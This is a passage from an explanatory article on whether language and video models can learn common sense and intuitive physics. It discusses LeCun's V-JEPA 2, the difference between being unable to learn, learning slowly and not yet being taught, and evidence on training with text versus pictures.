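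LeCun objects that such generators waste effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf. His alternative, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts a summary of the hidden part of a video rather than its exact appearance. Researchers at Meta trained such a model, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how an arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is direct evidence that learning to predict video can produce a model useful for action. But the video-only models that did little or no better than guessing on intuitive physics show that this kind of learning doesn't reliably produce even basic expectations about objects.

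### Cannot learn, learns slowly, or hasn't been taught

People who say that language models "can't" acquire common sense may mean any of three things. A low test score is compatible with all three, but further training should produce different results for each. The models may be unable to learn common sense from the kind of data they are trained on, however much they get, in which case scores should level off below the human level. They may be able to learn it but need far more data than a person does, in which case scores should keep rising slowly. Or they may not have had suitable training yet, in which case a modest number of the right examples should raise scores quickly.

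The word ratings and the large gains from training on questions about rooms and colored cubes both fit the last prediction, although those gains rarely carry over to other tasks. A system that needs separate training for every kind of object learns inefficiently.

The best evidence about inefficiency comes from the small models that researchers trained from scratch with and without pictures. The models trained without pictures became much better at spatial questions as they grew, and at the largest size, adding pictures helped less than doubling the size or the data did on average. At least for these written questions, pictures helped the models learn with less data what they could also learn from more text.

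LeCun often compares machines with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. This is a fair criticism of how inefficiently machines learn, though the teenager has already spent 17 years seeing and moving. Training on video doesn't remove the problem. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still couldn't be trusted to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

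The claim that a system can't learn something from text is strongest for bodily skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, because people can't fully put them into words. The claim has a poor record for facts that people could state but seldom do, as the example of the phone on the table shows. To prove a limit on learning such facts, researchers would have to train a frontier model on text alone and show that its scores stop improving below the human level. Developers now train nearly all their largest models on images as well, so that experiment may never happen.
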